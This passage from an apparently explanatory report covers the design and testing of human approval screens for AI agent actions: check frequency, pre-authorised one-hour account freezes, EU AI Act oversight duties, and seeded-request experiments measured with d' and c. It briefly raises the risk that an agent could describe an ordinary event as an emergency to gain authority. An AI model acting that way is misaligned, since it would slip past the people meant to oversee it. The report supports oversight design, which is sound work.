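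As a simplified example, suppose a task has 30 steps, each with a 3% chance of going wrong, and an error spoils every later step until the next check. Each check takes 20 seconds, each spoiled step takes 30 seconds to redo, and nothing goes wrong during the redoing. Checks and repairs then take an expected total of about 10 minutes with a check after every step, 3 minutes with a check after every six steps, and 6 minutes with a single check at the end.

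This reasoning works only for steps that someone can undo. If step 14 sends money abroad, a check after step 18 is too late, so an irreversible step needs its own check beforehand. Zhou and colleagues measured time and preferences, but not how many harmful actions people would have let through.

Showing fewer approval prompts may not make people more careful with the ones that remain. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts, but in Yan's experiment the groups that saw fewer prompts approved a larger share of overreaching actions. Software also should not treat repeated approval as a reason to stop asking. Salerno and colleagues warn that it may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

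### Grant authority in advance for emergencies

One objection to detailed screens and friction is that a real emergency requires consent within seconds. If an attacker is copying customer records, making a reviewer open a log and read a paragraph may lead to a more careful decision, but it also gives the attacker time to copy more records.

If an emergency leaves no time to read a request, a person can't meaningfully consent to it, and a faster Allow button would only record that they clicked. Similarly, the medical alarm guidance reproduced by Har-El describes automatic protection in treatment equipment as highly desirable, if not essential, where harm could develop too quickly for an operator to respond even to a good alarm.

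An organisation can provide that protection by authorising an agent in advance to act in specific cases. For example, it might allow the agent to freeze an account for up to one hour if an independent monitor detects more than 10,000 customer records leaving the account within a minute. The agent would have to notify a person immediately, and the freeze would end after the hour unless that person extended it. The people who write the rule can consider it calmly, test it and ask a colleague to argue against it.

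An agent's authority to act without approval in an emergency should cover only actions that are easy to reverse. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* lists permanently blocking a bank account among the actions that might need human approval, but a one-hour freeze does not raise the same concern. The trigger must also be something the agent can't influence, or the agent could gain this authority by describing an ordinary event as an emergency. An attacker might still trigger freezes to disrupt the business, so there must be a limit on how often the agent can use the authority.

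Rules written in advance work poorly when they only tell the agent to ask, as most did in Yan's experiment. Rules that name a specific case and give a trigger, an action and a time limit should work better, but no experiment has compared them with urgent approvals.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not prescribe labels, countdowns or expiry rules, but a screen that rushes people into deciding before they have reviewed the evidence would be hard to reconcile with effective oversight.

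These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to National Law Review. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report (2026). A coding agent that repairs a web shop would normally fall outside both groups.

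Consumer law already restricts false countdowns. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision. UK law has a similar ban, and the US Federal Trade Commission can treat a fake timer as a deceptive practice.

These rules protect consumers from traders, so they would cover a shopping assistant whose operator invents a deadline to sell something. They would not cover a company's internal approval screen with a meaningless 60-second timer, where avoiding false urgency is mostly a matter of good design.

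### One request, redrawn

The table shows a revised version of the overloaded request to run setup.py. In this version, the shop has already switched customers to its backup payment provider, which reduces the cost of waiting to $50 a minute.

| Part of the screen | Before | After | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | python3 setup.py | "Replaces the payment settings. Can also write to today's order database." Each claim links to the lines of code | Evidence for showing more facts; uncertain evidence for combining them |
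| Likelihood | Risk 82/100 | "About 2 in 100 similar scripts damaged data" | Judgment, with indirect evidence from alarms |
| Severity | Not shown | "Could erase a day's orders, worth $288,000. No backup since yesterday" | Judgment |
| Time of harm | Not shown | "Within a second of running" | Judgment |
| Cost of waiting | Critical | "About $50 a minute in lost sales" | Judgment |
| Deadline | 60-second countdown | "None. Without a reply, the script does not run and the backup provider stays on" | Evidence that timers make people hurry; judgment on the default |
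| Priority | Red | Middle of three levels: "Decide within the hour" | Engineering practice, untested on approvals |
| Friction | None | "Run now" works only after the reviewer opens the lines that affect orders | Mixed evidence |
| Choices | Allow, Deny | "Back up orders, then run", "Run now", "Refuse" | Judgment |

The new version takes longer to read, so it suits only requests routed to a person. It also lets the reviewer back up the orders, which is a better option than either original button. A four-minute backup would cost $200 in lost sales and remove most of the $5,760 expected loss.

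## How to test an approval screen for urgency effects

The redrawn payment-page request differs from the old one in nine ways, so comparing the two would not show whether the urgency signals did any harm. A test of urgency should change only how urgent the request looks.

### Four versions of each request

The organisation mixes seeded requests, some harmful and some harmless, into its reviewers' normal queue. Software randomly shows each one in a plain or an urgent version, both with the same true deadline. The organisation separately varies how much time the reviewer really has. The table shows the four versions of a request that arrives at 15:00.

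| Time available | Plain version | Urgent version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | "Decide by 15:10" | Red "Critical" label, countdown from 10:00 |
| 1 minute | "Decide by 15:01" | Red "Critical" label, countdown from 1:00 |

If the script takes five minutes to read, comparing the two ten-minute versions shows how the urgency label affects reviewers who have enough time. Comparing the two versions without the label shows the effect of a real time shortage. If the label does more damage with one minute than with ten, the label and the shortage each worsen the other's effect.

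Each seeded request should appear in all four versions, with different reviewers seeing each version, so that an easy request can't favour one version. Several people should also agree on the right answer beforehand. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not reached only moderate agreement (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Harmful test requests must never run, even if the reviewer approves them. Anthropic ensured this in its tester study by changing only the text of the prompt. If reviewers can open the script, the system also needs a harmful file for them to read, and must discard the approval.

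### What to record

A test needs to record how reviewers answer both harmful and harmless requests. Their speed and confidence are poor substitutes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

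The system should also log how long each decision took and which evidence the reviewer opened. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and looked at results, but their checks did not turn up the evidence needed to reveal a hidden defect. Because a reviewer can open a file without examining it, the log for setup.py should show whether the reviewer reached the harmful line, not just whether the file was open.

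Reviewers' questions need their own category, because a reviewer who asks what a script does has neither approved nor refused it. Expired approval requests need one too, because if silence counts as refusal, a harmful request that timed out would otherwise be recorded as one the reviewer caught.

Finally, the log should include the request's position in the session. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in the session. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport screening, cites a study in which detection fell after only ten minutes when workload was high.

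### From four counts to two measures

Suppose reviewers see 370 harmful and 370 harmless requests in the plain version. They refuse 63 harmful and 11 harmless requests and approve the rest. Peh and colleagues recommend adding a half to each of the four counts, because a rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z-score. The catch rate is then 63.5/371, or 17.1%, and the wrongful rejection rate is 11.5/371, or 3.1%. Their z-scores are −0.95 and −1.87.

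d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful rejection rate) = −0.95 + 1.87 = 0.92

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(wrongful rejection rate)] = ½ × (0.95 + 1.87) = 1.41

Here c is the position of the decision threshold, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the average harmful and average harmless impressions. A higher c means reviewers need more evidence before they refuse. The earlier measure, β, equals e^(d′ × c), but c is easier to interpret here because a change in d′ alone can change β.

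Now suppose the catch rate falls to 10% in the urgent version. Three different causes could produce that fall.

| Version and cause | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63 of 370 | 11 of 370 | 0.92 | 1.41 |
| Urgent, reviewers demand more evidence | 37 of 370 | 5 of 370 | 0.90 | 1.73 |
| Urgent, reviewers read everything less well | 37 of 370 | 20 of 370 | 0.32 | 1.44 |
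| Urgent, reviewers approve four in ten unread | 37 of 370 | 6 of 370 | 0.83 | 1.69 |

The second and third rows are easy to tell apart because a moved threshold raises c and leaves d′ almost unchanged, while poorer reading lowers d′. Accuracy alone would not separate them reliably. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that accuracy can change because a reviewer sees the difference better or has only become more suspicious.

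The last row is easy to mistake for a moved threshold. Reviewers who approve some requests unread miss harmful ones but also wrongly reject fewer harmless ones, so d′ barely falls. The log of opened evidence can distinguish the two. If the threshold moved, reviewers should open the script and reach the harmful line as often as before, but approve the script anyway. If they cut the examination short, many scripts should stay closed or half-read. Decision time is weaker evidence, because a reviewer who leans towards approval from the start also decides faster.

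*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model of visual search with two thresholds, one for how much evidence identifies an item as the target and one for how long to search before giving up. An organisation could test whether urgency affects the second threshold by placing the harmful line near the top of some scripts and near the bottom of others. If urgency makes reviewers give up sooner, most of the harmful lines they miss should be near the bottom.

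### How many requests the test needs

For two versions and one harmful request per reviewer, the number needed in each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a fall from 17%, the rate Anthropic's testers achieved early in a session, to 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.231 / 0.0049, or about 370. The test therefore needs 740 reviewers. A fall from 17% to 14% would take about 2,300 in each version.

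Detecting the 7-point fall separately at each time limit would take 1,480 reviewers across all four versions. Detecting a 7-point difference in the label's effect between the time limits would take roughly twice as many.

These numbers are for the catch rate. Estimates of d′ are less certain, mainly because reviewers refuse so few harmless requests. With the counts above, the 95% interval for the change in d′ between the first two rows runs from a fall of about 0.5 to a rise of about 0.5, so the test could not rule out a serious loss of discrimination. Harmless requests are easy to add, and ten per reviewer would nearly halve that interval if the answers were independent.

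Few companies have 740 reviewers, so most would have to give each reviewer several harmful requests. Ten answers from one reviewer are less informative than one answer from each of ten reviewers, because one person's answers tend to be similar. Suppose each reviewer gets ten harmful requests and the correlation between a reviewer's answers is 0.2.

| Design | Harmful requests per version | Reviewers in total |
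|---|---|---|
| One request per reviewer | 370 | 740 |
| Ten per reviewer, all in one version | 1,036 | about 210 |
| Ten per reviewer, five in each version | 296 | about 60 |

In the second design, the correlation multiplies the number of requests needed by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The third design is the most efficient because it compares each reviewer with themselves, so differences between careful and careless people don't affect the comparison. It assumes the label affects everyone similarly. The analysis must treat answers from the same person as related, or it will overstate how certain the result is.

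Only repeated cases can reveal the split described earlier, in which half a team treats "Critical" as a reason to approve and the other half treats it as a warning.

However, using the urgent version may affect how people later handle the plain one. In the puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who had worked under timers kept working quickly after the timers disappeared. Giving each reviewer one version for a week at a time, in random order, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

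### False weapons in airport luggage

Airports have tested screeners with seeded cases for decades. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that the screener then sees a message showing whether they caught or missed the projected item. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* says the company has supported Britain's regulated use of the method for over 20 years.

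In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected images of prohibited items that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The system aimed to add an item to 2.9% of bags. Screeners who caught more projected items also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. A score one standard deviation higher on the projected items went with nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

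The scores said little about an individual until that person had seen many images. It took about 100 to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences rather than chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, which took 214 images on average. They found that a standard formula predicted how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

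new reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If approvals behaved like luggage screening, a score from ten seeded requests would have a reliability of 0.07/0.37, or about 0.19, so a ranking of reviewers by that score would mostly reflect luck.

The airport system projects items into real bags, so it records misses but not false alarms, and screeners reject many real bags for other reasons, such as too much liquid. Buser and colleagues therefore could not calculate d′. An approval test should include seeded harmless requests so that it can also record false alarms.

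### Habituation tests for reviewers of financial agents

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, proposes a similar test, which it calls habituation testing, for people who approve the actions of banks' AI agents. The bank would occasionally insert a proposal that is harmless but materially wrong, block it from taking effect, and record whether the reviewer caught it.

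A poor result could lead the bank to reclassify the agent from one that needs approval for each material action to one that handles the whole task and asks a person for help only when needed.

The draft sets no pass mark and says the link between test results and classification still needs field testing. It also lists as an open question whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. It does not propose varying urgency, but a bank that already inserted wrong proposals could randomise how urgent those proposals look.

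### Drawbacks

Reviewers who know about seeded requests may look harder than usual and may learn to recognise them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images look artificial. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught 79% of real items in covert tests and a larger share of projected ones. A seeded script with an odd file name or an unfamiliar style could inflate catch rates in the same way.

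Seeded harmful requests are also likely to be more common than real ones, which can change how much evidence people need before they reject a request. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people needed much more evidence to report a target when targets were rare. They found no reliable change in d′, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in the evidence needed, so the average shift may be too high.

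Epping, Caplin and colleagues showed in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) that seeded cases alone can cause such a shift. In their field experiment, 290 people judged whether images showed cancerous blood cells. A third of the images were seeded with known answers, and people received immediate feedback on these and could win prizes based on them. When the share of cancerous cells in the seeded images rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms on the other images, where the share stayed at 20%.

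A company might welcome that extra vigilance, but it would make the test overstate how many harmful requests reviewers normally catch. Using the same share of seeded requests in every version keeps the comparison fair. Withholding feedback until the end should also help, because Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after each answer whether they were right.

Seeded requests that are too easy could make reviewers less thorough. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious, 2022) found that the time people take to find targets influences how long they search before giving up. If every planted fault is in the first few lines, reviewers may learn to stop reading there.

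The test can also make reviewers trust the labels less. In the earlier calibration example, 10 of 50 "Critical" requests were time-sensitive. Adding 50 seeded requests with the same label would cut that share from 20% to 10%, and a reviewer might then dismiss a real emergency as another test. Urgent seeded requests should therefore be a small fraction of all urgent requests, even if this makes the test take longer.

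Reviewers deserve to know that their employer uses seeded requests, what it records and who sees the results. The employer can tell them this without revealing which requests are seeded or that the test concerns urgency. The financial draft calls for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people. Reporting results only for whole teams would be one such safeguard. It would lose little information, since a few seeded requests are almost no evidence about an individual.

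Catch rates in the studies of agent users ranged from 13.6% to about 66%, which suggests that a rate measured on one task does not apply to another. The difference in catch rate between the plain and urgent versions may carry over better than either rate, but no one has shown that it does. A company whose agents both edit code and send payments should test the two tasks separately.
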